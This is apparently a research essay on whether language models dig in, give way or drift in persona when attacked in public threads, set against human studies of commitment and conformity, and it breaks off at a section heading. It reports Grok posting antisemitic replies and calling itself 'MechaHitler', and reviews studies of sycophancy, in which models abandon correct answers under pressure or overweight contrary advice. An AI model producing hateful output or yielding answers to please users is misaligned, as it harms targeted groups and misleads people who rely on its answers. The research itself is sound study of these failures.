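# Do Language Models Dig In? Commitment to a Persona in Hostile Public Conversations

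## The question and how to measure it

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and once called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok is a language model, a program that writes text in response to text, and it posts in public threads where anyone can read, answer or attack its replies. When users attack a model for a position, it may state the position more strongly, give it up, or come to sound like a different character. The question is which of these happens and why, including whether the model's own earlier words push it further in the same direction and what an audience and its reactions add. Psychologists have asked a similar question about people, for whom a public commitment can make backing down harder, but a model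 takes part in a conversation differently from any person.

### How a model takes part in a thread

A model writes each reply from its context, which is all the text it receives for that reply, including instructions, other people's messages and its own earlier replies. Nothing else carries over from one reply to the next, so an earlier post can affect a later one only if a program puts it back into the context. Anthropic explains in its developer guide *Using the Messages API* that the interface to its Claude models is stateless, so the developer's program normally sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI describes its own models the same way in *Conversation state*. Both companies can also store a conversation so that the developer need not resend it, but the model still works from the stored text, and OpenAI bills the earlier messages as input each time.

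The model's "own earlier words" are therefore just whatever text the interface places in the model's turns. Anthropic tells developers that they may fill those turns with words Claude never wrote. Experimenters rely on this to plant an answer and see what the model writes next.

A model also has no information that its reply will be public unless the context supplies some, such as a line in the instructions or a string of usernames. Many simulations of social networks leave this out. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), for example, agents read and answer one another's posts, but they get no information about who reads their own. Such a design can measure the effect of other participants' messages but not the effect of being watched.

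The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation. Together with training and the conversation so far, it sets the model's persona, which is the manner, values and self-description that the model presents. A stance is a position on a single question. For example, a bot with the persona of a courteous local guide may hold the stance that the town should close its main street to cars. It can drop that stance and stay courteous, or keep it and become contemptuous.

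A reply bot is a small program that watches for posts mentioning its account, collects whatever other text its developer wants the model to have, puts that text under the system prompt, sends it all to the model and publishes the result. The model sees only as much of the thread as the program collects, and X provides little of it by default. According to X's *data dictionary*, a request for a post returns only its text, ID and edit history unless the developer asks for more. Counts of likes, replies, reposts and views are in a separate field, which gives the totals at the time of the request. To get the rest of the thread, the program must run another search using the ID that all posts in the thread share, as X's *Conversation ID* explains.

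On Bluesky, a rival network, the developer sets how many levels of earlier posts and replies to fetch, using the options described in Bluesky's *Viewing threads*. Skyware, a code library for Bluesky bots, fetches one level in each direction by default, according to its *interface BotGetPostOptions*. With that default, a bot that receives a direct reply gets its own last post back and nothing older. If a second user then replies to the first, the post one level up is the first user's, and the context no longer includes the bot's own post. A developer who fetches everything still has to decide whether to put the bot's old posts in the model's own turns or in a transcript with everyone else's.

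Vote counts may matter less in practice than one would expect. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild* (2026), sampled 41,735 exchanges with Grok on X between August and November 2025. About half of the requests came deep in a thread, where there was already plenty of other people's text to pass to the bot. But after two days the median Grok reply had 20 views and three quarters had no likes, so a bot that did receive its own like counts would mostly receive zeros.

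### Three outcomes and four sources of escalation

Entrenchment is holding a stance or persona more firmly because one has already expressed it, beyond what the evidence warrants. Capitulation is giving up a stance under pressure without a good reason. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. Persona drift is movement away from the starting persona during a conversation, in any direction.

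A model should keep a correct answer when someone argues badly against it, so firmness alone does not show that a model is entrenched. Mei and colleagues found that Grok often defended its replies with phrases like "I stand by the facts", but also that it apologised and changed its view when it found that it had made a mistake.

Giving way is just as ambiguous. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models' answers to arithmetic problems, where every change of answer is either a correction or an error. Under most of the civil objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in 70 to 91 per cent of its replies, compared with 15 per cent without an objection, and usually ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when a user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A count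 of changed answers would show both models giving way. Most public arguments have no known right answer, so a test of whether models give way on opinions has to use objections that bring no new evidence.

How a model's position changes during a conversation matters as well as where it ends up. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a second model to label every reply in 300 five-turn conversations as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. Only 31.5 per cent of the conversations kept the same label from the first turn to the last. Models typically began neutral and moved toward the user's side, which a single score for the whole conversation would not show.

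Escalation means that replies become more extreme, confident or hostile over successive turns, and it has at least four possible causes. One is that an operator may have instructed the model to be blunt or provocative. Another is imitation, since a model that reads twenty angry posts may write another by copying their tone, without being committed to a position. xAI's account of Grok's July posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, combined these two causes. xAI said that instructions to match a post's tone had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

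The third possible source is the model's own words, which can return to it by routes other than its earlier turns in the conversation. For example, according to Willison, xAI reported that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname and found the meme about its "MechaHitler" posts. Lastly, the persona may have been extreme from the start but not shown it because the early questions were too mild, in which case only the provocation increased.

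Each explanation can be tested in a different way. An experimenter can change the system prompt, rewrite the other users' posts in a calm tone while keeping their content, remove the model's earlier replies, or ask the model the last and most provocative question in a new conversation. If the reply in the new conversation is just as extreme, the conversation history did not cause it.

### The three effects as differences

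Let s be a stance and let P(s | context) be the probability that the model repeats s when it writes from that context. The context has four parts: a base B, made up of the system prompt and the post that opened the thread; the model's own earlier replies O; a notice V that its replies are visible to the public; and other participants' reactions R. Each effect compares the full context with one that lacks a single part:

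- Self-commitment effect = P(s | B, O, V, R) − P(s | B, V, R)
- Publicity effect = P(s | B, O, V, R) − P(s | B, O, R)
- Audience effect = P(s | B, O, V, R) − P(s | B, O, V)

A positive number means that the part makes the model more likely to repeat the stance. Capitulation to a hostile crowd would appear as a negative audience effect, provided the crowd offers no good argument. The three effects can also depend on one another. For example, mockery might have a large effect on a model that has already spoken but none on one that hasn't. An experimenter needs all eight combinations of O, V and R to measure this dependence.

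Deleting the model's replies is harder than it looks, because the reactions often quote them. One remedy is to keep the words and credit them to another user, which separates the effect of having said something from the effect of its being on the page. Another is to change the earlier answer instead of deleting it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, writes either Yes or No into the model's first turn and then asks a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". The two conversations differ in exactly one token, the unit of text that a model processes. Armstrong then compares the second answers:

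- ℓ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)
- coupling = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No)

ℓ is the log-odds of Yes. On this scale, a move from 0.98 to 0.99, which halves the remaining doubt, is a change of 0.70, while a move from 0.50 to 0.51 is a change of only 0.04. In plain probabilities, both moves are 0.01, so a model that starts out nearly certain has almost no room to show hardening. The starting point also matters for giving way. Huang and Zhang found that a user's contrary opinion moved models about 40 percentage points more on moral questions a model had answered inconsistently than on those it always answered the same way. Armstrong's design tests only self-commitment, and Huang and Zhang vary the committed answer and one user's objection, but neither study includes a public conversation.

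Small mistakes in building the contexts can reverse a result. SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, compared objections made before the model answers with objections made after, and reported more caving to the early ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at the two mildest levels, only the early objection named a rival answer. When the late objection named one too, the ordering reversed in three of the five model conditions tested. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B then followed the user 33 points less often when the objection came early than when it came late. This bears on self-commitment because only the late objection comes after the model has given its own answer. In those three conditions, the models gave way more after they had answered, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

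Estimating P takes repeated sampling, since a model given the same context twice may reply differently. A model that caves a fifth of the time will appear never to cave if the experimenter looks only at its most likely reply. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A bot posts that a town should close its main street to cars. Other users mock it three times without adding an argument, and it answers each time, making four posts in all. An experimenter saves the context that preceded each post, has the model write 200 replies from each context, and calculates the share that take the uncompromising position that cars should be banned without exception. The shares are 0.50, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.83.

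The experimenter then rebuilds the fourth context with one part missing at a time, putting neutral text of the same length in the gap.

| Context for the fourth post | Share of uncompromising replies | Difference from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.83 | – |
| Without the bot's own earlier posts | 0.57 | 0.26 (self-commitment) |
| Without the notice that the thread is public | 0.81 | 0.02 (publicity) |
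| Without the other users' reactions | 0.79 | 0.04 (audience) |
| Without all three | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The bot's own posts caused most of the hardening, with an effect of 0.26. With 200 replies per context, the standard error of a difference between two shares is about 0.04, so the publicity and audience effects could both be noise, but 0.26 is too large to be. The hardening counts as entrenchment because the mockery contained no evidence. The three separate effects add up to 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 in the last row, which can happen when effects interact. The four scores from the thread can't be used to tell what caused the climb from 0.50 to 0.83. The audience would have been the cause if removing the bot's posts had left the share at 0.80 and removing the reactions had cut it to 0.55, but the four scores would have been the same.

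### Why a rising score needs a control

In the bottom row of the table the share is 0.53, slightly above the 0.50 of the first post, although nobody has attacked the bot and it has no earlier posts to stay consistent with. Real conversations also drift without outside pressure. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that the values models expressed shifted between the first and last turn even when nobody was steering them. Nasim and Fay ran their simulated network on eight claims, with and without rival campaigns. Opinions drifted even without a campaign. The amount of drift varied widely between claims, and on some it made up a sizeable fraction of the campaigns' apparent effect.

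A model's answer can also change by chance. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 80 per cent of fresh attempts, but calls it wrong this time. A second attempt that ignored the first would return to "acceptable" 80 per cent of the time, even if nobody objected. Huang and Zhang use such an independent second attempt as a baseline, and they measure the effect of pressure by comparing each conversation with a replay that deletes only the user's objection. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers in those replays, and without this control those changes would count as yielding.

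The control also has to match the conversation's length. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests how agents cope when users change their requirements, and its control conversations have the same number of turns, but the user only confirms that nothing has changed. One model scored 0.778 when it received everything in a single message, 0.734 in the control conversations, and 0.469 when the requirements changed. Length accounts for 0.044 of the loss and the changing requirements for the other 0.265. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) uses a simpler control, in which the user only ever writes "Continue."

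Observers of real threads seldom have such a control. They can count and score the bot's posts, but they cannot rerun the thread without the hostile replies. Threads long enough to show a trend are also likely to be the ones in which somebody kept arguing.

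## Public commitment and audience feedback in people

Unlike observers of real threads, psychologists can script what the other people in the room say and vary only what a participant has already said and who will know about it. Researchers have since run several of these experiments on language models. The human results serve as the baseline, though some of the best-known ones are weaker than their reputation suggests.

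### Writing a judgment down before the group disagrees

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tested 101 students at New York University on a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. The student sees a line and picks which of three other lines has the same length. The answer is easy, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants, who secretly work for the experimenter, all give the same wrong answer. Each student did 18 trials with the lines in view and 18 from memory, so each had 24 chances to repeat the group's wrong answer.

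Some students wrote down their judgment before they learned what the others thought. One group wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy slate that goes blank when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased it after every trial. A second group wrote on unsigned sheets of paper that nobody would collect. A third group signed their sheets and knew that the experimenter would take them. Students sat either face to face with the others or behind partitions, where lights supposedly showed the others' answers.

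| What the student did first | Errors, face to face | Errors, behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a Magic Pad | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Students made far fewer errors when they wrote their judgments down. Part of this effect did not depend on an audience, because students behind partitions made about six errors without writing and about two fewer when they wrote only on the Magic Pad.

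The size of the publicity effect depends on which private condition is compared with the signed sheet. Students who signed their sheets made about 2.5 fewer errors, out of 24 chances to err, than students who used the Magic Pad. Compared with leaving the sheet unsigned, signing it made no difference when students sat behind partitions and was associated with more errors when they sat face to face. Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that a public commitment would hold people more firmly than a private one. To explain the result, they offered a hunch that ink on paper felt public even when nobody was going to collect it.

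The difference may come from having a lasting record rather than a reader, since the sheet kept every earlier judgment in front of the student and the pad kept none. A record and a reader are hard to separate in people, but an experimenter can vary them independently with a model.

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two ways a group can influence someone. Under informational influence, a person takes the others' judgments as evidence. Under normative influence, a person conforms to expectations, which may be the group's, another person's or the person's own. Deutsch and Gerard offered one set of students theatre tickets if their group was among the five most accurate. These students sat behind partitions and wrote nothing down. They averaged 12.47 errors, compared with 5.92 for students with no shared prize, even though every error hurt their group's chances. Seven of the fifteen students offered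 the prize mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

Students who began with the harder memory trials averaged 5.71 errors over both series, against 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that yielding once made it easier to yield again, although a difficult start may simply have lowered the students' confidence.

The groups in the table had only 11 to 13 students each, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Because the judgments students committed to were usually correct, the experiment shows that commitment made them less likely to capitulate, but not that it entrenched them.

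### Responsibility for a failing choice

Research on escalation of commitment studies people who persist when the evidence is against them. The psychologist Barry Staw reported the founding experiment in 1976, following his 1974 working paper *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He varied whether people were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had turned out well or badly. People increased their commitment to a failing course when they were responsible for the failure. The comparison with people who were not responsible matters because bad news can be a sound reason to spend more, for example when a project is short of money. If only those who made the original choice spend more, it is more likely that they want to justify it.

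The result has not replicated well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

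More evidence supports a related claim, that people persist when they have already spent a lot. Jackson and colleagues (2018) report that a 2012 review of more than 160 studies found strong evidence linking earlier spending of money and time to greater escalation of commitment. They also point out that most of this research examines a single decision, while managers often face the same decision repeatedly. A bot in a thread also faces a repeated decision, since each hostile reply is another occasion to defend or withdraw the original post.

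### Playing a part in public

The psychologist Dianne Tice studied something closer to persona than the decisions Staw studied or the judgments Deutsch and Gerard studied. In the experiments she published in 1992 as *Self-Concept Change and Self-Presentation*, people presented themselves as having a particular trait, either publicly to someone who could identify them or privately and anonymously. When they described themselves afterwards, the descriptions given by the public group had shifted further toward that trait.

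Tice and Wallace, in *The Reflected Self*, describe a process that would explain this. People come to see themselves as they believe others see them. In their example, a woman who learns that her family and friends think she paints well starts to think of herself as artistically talented. If public performances change people in this way, the change depends on what the performer believes the audience now thinks.

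Of the older findings, Tice's is the most direct evidence that publicity itself changes people, but it concerns how people describe themselves. It doesn't show that publicity also makes people hold on to a position in an argument, and Deutsch and Gerard's results with signed sheets are a reason to doubt that it does.

### Why saying something might change a person

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people's own words affect their later views. Leon Festinger argued in his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance that people feel uncomfortable when they notice an inconsistency between what they think and what they have done, and can relieve the discomfort by changing what they think. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, explains the effect without discomfort. People work out their own attitudes partly from their own behaviour, as an outside observer would. For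 example, a person who has just argued for higher taxes concludes that they must be fairly in favour of them.

A third explanation is impression management, or concern for how one looks to others. People keep to what they said, whether or not they still believe it, because reversing themselves may make them seem weak or unreliable. A fourth possibility is self-persuasion. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a position may find some of them convincing.

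The explanations lead to different expectations for a system that has no reputation to protect.

| Explanation | What keeps people to their words | What to expect of a system with no reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort at an inconsistency | No change, unless it has a state that works like discomfort |
| Self-perception | An inference from their own past behaviour | A change in public and in private, but only while the words are credited to the system |
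| Impression management | The cost of looking inconsistent | No change, unless it has learned to write like people who bear that cost |
| Self-persuasion | The arguments they came up with | A change that depends on the arguments and needs no audience |

Bem's theory applies most easily to a language model, because the model reads its earlier reply as text in the context, much like the outside observer Bem had in mind. On this theory, crediting the earlier reply to another user should remove its effect, because the reply is no longer evidence about the model. If self-persuasion is the cause, a reply with good arguments should keep much of its effect whoever it is credited to, while a bare "yes" should have little effect.

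Impression management could explain why a model digs in, even though the model has nothing to lose by backing down. The model learned to write from people who did have something to lose, and it may reproduce their habits. If a model held its position more firmly only when told that its replies were public, that result would fit this explanation, but it would not show that the model cares about its reputation.

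### Free choice in 39 laboratories

The main experimental evidence for dissonance comes from induced compliance, a procedure in which researchers get people to argue for something they oppose and then ask what they think. In the standard version, researchers tell some participants that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others. On the usual account, people who felt free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this pattern, with ten people in each condition and a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

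In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a modified version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and registered their main analyses before collecting the data. In nearly all the laboratories, the task was to write arguments for raising tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. One group was told that taking part was completely up to them, agreed aloud and signed a form. A second group was simply told to write the arguments. A third group, like the first, was told they could refuse, but wrote about other policies a committee might consider.

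Free choice made no detectable difference. The table gives the average change among the 2,723 students who rated the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9 both before and after.

| What the student wrote | Free to refuse? | Change toward favouring the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees | Yes | 1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees | No | 0.97 |
| Arguments about other policies | Yes | 0.47 |

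The instruction about choice did affect how free students felt to decline. On another nine-point scale, the first group rated that freedom at 6.50 and the second at 4.44. The experiment was also large enough to detect a small effect, since the team had planned its sample around an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of choice on attitudes after the essay ran from −0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations.

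Writing the arguments raised the students' ratings by about half a point more than writing on another subject did. The students were less opposed afterwards but still opposed, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 9. Ratings in the third group also rose, by 0.47, so without that group for comparison the effect of writing would have looked twice as large.

The replication does not settle which explanation is right. Students who argued for higher fees reported more conflict than those who wrote about other policies, which Vaidis and colleagues count against self-perception, a process that involves no discomfort. But among students who argued for higher fees by choice, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to the increase, which does not fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the conflict. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious here because they did not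 design the study to test the role of feelings. Discomfort might also accompany self-persuasion without causing any of the change. The researchers could not rule out self-persuasion, and it explains the main result simply, since both groups that moved further spent several minutes thinking of reasons for the increase.

In the replication, students shifted toward the essay they had to write, and those told that they could refuse shifted no further. The lack of a further shift in a model therefore wouldn't distinguish it from these students. The replication doesn't test the effect of publicity, because all three groups expected a committee to read their work.

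### Observers trust people who persist

An audience can give people a reason to persist even when persisting is a mistake. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, gave 429 people a story about a chief executive who has completed 90 per cent of a product's development when a competitor launches a better one. In one version, the executive pays to finish the inferior product, and in the other, the executive abandons it. Readers rated the executive who carried on higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in rated ability was smaller and not statistically significant. Readers also rated the persistent executive as funnier, so part of the effect may be that they liked that executive more in general.

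A second experiment, with 602 people, added real money. Each participant learned which choice another player had supposedly made in the same story, and could then send that player part of a small bonus. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. People sent 60 per cent of the bonus to players who had carried on and 47 per cent to players who had cut their losses.

Observers seem to reward consistency. In related experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who kept investing as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment.

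If persisting earns trust, people should persist more when someone is watching. In their third experiment, Dorison and colleagues put 1,589 people in the role of the player. Half learned that an observer would see whether they carried on with the failing product and could take it into account when sending money. The other half learned that the observer would never know. Being watched had no detectable effect: the odds of carrying on were 1.05 times as high in public as in private, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.32. This makes a large effect of publicity unlikely, but the odds could still be up to about a third higher in public.

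Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalized how others would judge them, and so consider their reputation even when alone. If so, a private condition does not remove impression management from an experiment on people. The same could be true of a model that has learned from people's writing, in which case a publicity effect of zero would not show whether concern for reputation shaped its answers.

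### Likes, shares and the tone of the room

Observers in the trust experiments judged a choice once, whereas people on social media receive reactions every day and can adjust to them. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examines this adjustment in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of the US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines removed from a plane by force. The researchers used a classifier trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to identify which tweets expressed moral outrage.

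Users whose outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small. When the feedback doubled, outrage rose by 2 to 3 per cent, so someone who normally wrote ten outraged tweets a day would write one extra every three to five days. The estimate controls for how much a user tweeted, how many followers they had, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. But this is still a correlation, and news events could raise both feedback and outrage.

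Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme also expressed more outrage, even after Brady and colleagues controlled for the users' own politics. Likes and shares had less effect on what people in those networks wrote next, possibly because they could already see from other posts what was normal there.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested cause and effect on a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their new network. Half saw a feed with nine outraged tweets, and half saw a feed with none. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, people who had seen the outraged feed picked the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the calm feed leaned toward the neutral one. In the first experiment,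 outraged tweets then earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more and more often. In the second, tweets that matched the feed's norm earned more likes, and people who had seen the calm feed chose outraged tweets less often over time.

Feedback can therefore push people either way, depending on what it rewards. The experiments are less informative about conviction, because participants chose among other people's tweets and had an incentive to collect likes. Brady and colleagues say they measured how people express outrage, not whether they feel it.

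Readers also tend to overestimate how angry a writer is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they were about what they had just posted, and asked other people to judge the same posts. The observers consistently rated the users as more outraged than the users had reported. People who score a thread for escalation by reading it could likewise overestimate the anger in a bot's replies.

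### What a human-like model should do

None of these audiences attacks anyone. Asch's confederates give wrong answers without comment, the observers in the trust experiments only watch and send money, and Twitter's likes and shares are forms of approval. The closest thing to a negative reaction in the Twitter data is a post getting less feedback than usual. Users expressed less outrage after such posts in the Kavanaugh sample, but there was no reliable effect in the United sample. These studies are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to mockery or abuse, and they don't support any prediction about how models would respond.

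They do support several others. A model could satisfy them all by imitating human writing, so a match would not show that the causes are the same.

1. A model that has already answered should follow a wrong majority less often than one that has not, even if nobody else saw its answer.
2. A model that begins by giving way should give way more readily later. The evidence for this is one difference in Deutsch and Gerard's data, which has another possible explanation.
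3. Telling a model that its stance is public should add little to the effect of having stated it. Publicity should matter more for how the model describes itself, if Tice's finding holds.
4. Writing arguments for an assigned position should move a model modestly toward that position, and being free to refuse should make no difference.
5. A model should be more willing to continue a failing project if it has already spent a lot on it. Whether it chose the project or inherited it may not matter, given the weak replications of Staw's result.
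6. Likes should strengthen whichever tone they reward, calm or outraged. The tone of the surrounding posts should affect a model's first reply, before it has received any likes, and likes should make less difference where outrage is already normal.

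## Experiments that show, hide or misattribute a model's earlier answer

An experimenter can remove a model's earlier answer from its context and keep everything else the same, whereas Deutsch and Gerard could not make a student forget a judgment.

Removing the text of an earlier answer can remove the model's commitment to it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. When they wrote a particular choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A model might retain a hidden choice in other settings, but this one had no choice to stay consistent with until one was written into the context.

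### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran the cleanest test of the self-commitment effect. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then gave the model a second prompt containing the question, its first reply and a new message from the user. In half of the conditions, the first reply appeared as the model had written it. In the other half, the researchers replaced it with "My answer is xx" and explained the replacement in the user's message.

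The user's message also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answers and accuracy. Gemma then gave a final answer and was allowed to change its first answer. It answered every question under all 36 combinations of display, advice and accuracy.

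Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when the first answer was shown and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. These averages combine trials with and without opposing advice. Without advice, Gemma never changed an answer that was shown. It changed roughly 12 per cent of hidden answers, a figure inferred from the averages, and those changes reflect chance variation between two attempts at the same question. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma switched in 39.2 per cent of trials with the answer shown and in 85.0 per cent with it hidden. The self-commitment effect was therefore about 12 percentage points without advice and 46 points with opposing advice. The effect without advice could not have been much larger, because Gemma repeated about 88 per cent of its answers even when they were hidden.

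Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probabilities that the model gave to each option as it answered. They rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average.

Kumaran and colleagues call this pattern choice-supportive bias. Psychologists often use the term more narrowly, for people remembering or rating the option they chose as better than it was. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for this narrower bias, using tasks adapted from human studies, and found that models may also favour their first choice when judging options.

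Three other models also changed their answers less often when the first answer was shown. They differed in how well this held up against contrary advice:

| Model | Switched after contrary advice, answer hidden | Switched after contrary advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |

GPT-4o is the important exception. Without advice, it changed 0.7 per cent of its answers when they were shown and 35.2 per cent when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, showing the earlier answer barely reduced switching. The hidden condition itself may explain part of the gap without advice. GPT-4o's confidence fell by about 0.15 when it read only that its answer had been replaced, perhaps because the replacement suggested that something was wrong with the answer. Gemma 3 12B showed no such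 fall. Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse a fifth model, from DeepSeek, any further because it switched more often after agreement than after disagreement.

Gupta and colleagues found that some models gave way more after they had answered, which seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' result. But Gupta and colleagues' comparison also changes where the objection comes in the conversation, while Kumaran and colleagues remove only the answer. All these figures are from the July 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

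### Is the model just copying?

A model that copied its earlier answer without processing the question again would also change its answer less often. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that Gemma always got right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of the substituted wrong answers and 8.8 per cent of its own correct ones, so it was clearly still processing the question. But the control is less informative about hard questions, because a model that is unsure of a city's latitude has less basis for changing the answer already given.

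Some models copy their earlier replies word for word. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports tests on six models that answer a series of questions about a video. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with the single word "Noted.", Kimi-VL-A3B gave "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions. Four of the six models did better with "Noted." than with their own earlier replies. Planting a wrong answer in the earlier replies lowered the accuracy of all six, by 2.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The final answers also depended more on the video when the earlier replies were removed, so the models had been relying partly on those replies instead of the video.

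Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the context than on facts they learned in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented a set of cities and gave Gemma all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The effect remained. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2 per cent of trials when the earlier answer was shown and 33.2 per cent when it was hidden.

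The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed that answer in 33.2 per cent of trials when it was shown and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Bem's self-perception theory predicts this result, but Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. The experiment shows that authorship matters, but it doesn't establish that such a drive is the reason. Some of the difference could also come from the new prompt's warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, because the original prompt contained no such warning about Gemma's own answer.

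### Too much weight on contrary advice

Gemma's reluctance to change a visible answer went along with an opposite error, which was to overreact to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who updates exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says a. The adviser would say a 30 per cent of the time if b were correct and 70 per cent of the time if a were correct. Bayes' rule then gives:

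P(b is correct | adviser says a) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The ideal reasoner loses 0.17 of its confidence and keeps b. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have, averaged over all levels of accuracy. At that rate, Gemma would lose 0.43 in this example, end at about 0.37 and switch to a. If the adviser had said b instead, the ideal reasoner's confidence would have risen to 0.90. Gemma's response to supportive advice was close to ideal, at 1.1 times the correct size.

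By the same formula, the two answers are equally likely when confidence in the first equals the adviser's accuracy, so an ideal reasoner switches only when its confidence is lower than that. For advisers with 50, 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, the switching points should be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Gemma's were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.77.

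The two errors partly cancel. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was shown. Showing the answer therefore brought Gemma's confidence closer to the correct level, although for the wrong reason. GPT-4o's confidence was still 0.25 too low when its answer was shown.

People usually err in the other direction, giving advice too little weight. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* measures how far people move from their own estimate toward an adviser's. If both estimates are equally noisy, it is best to move halfway, a weight of 0.5. Participants in the first of its three studies gave advice a weight of 0.24. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people who received contrary advice about a perceptual choice reversed their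 choice 29.5 per cent of the time, and more often when they had been wrong. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Gemma's 39.2 per cent. But in these models, excessive yielding is at least as large a problem as stubbornness.

Gemma's adviser only supplied an answer and an accuracy figure. It didn't argue or mock, and the prompt didn't mention an audience or give Gemma a persona to keep up.

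### Planting an answer the model never gave

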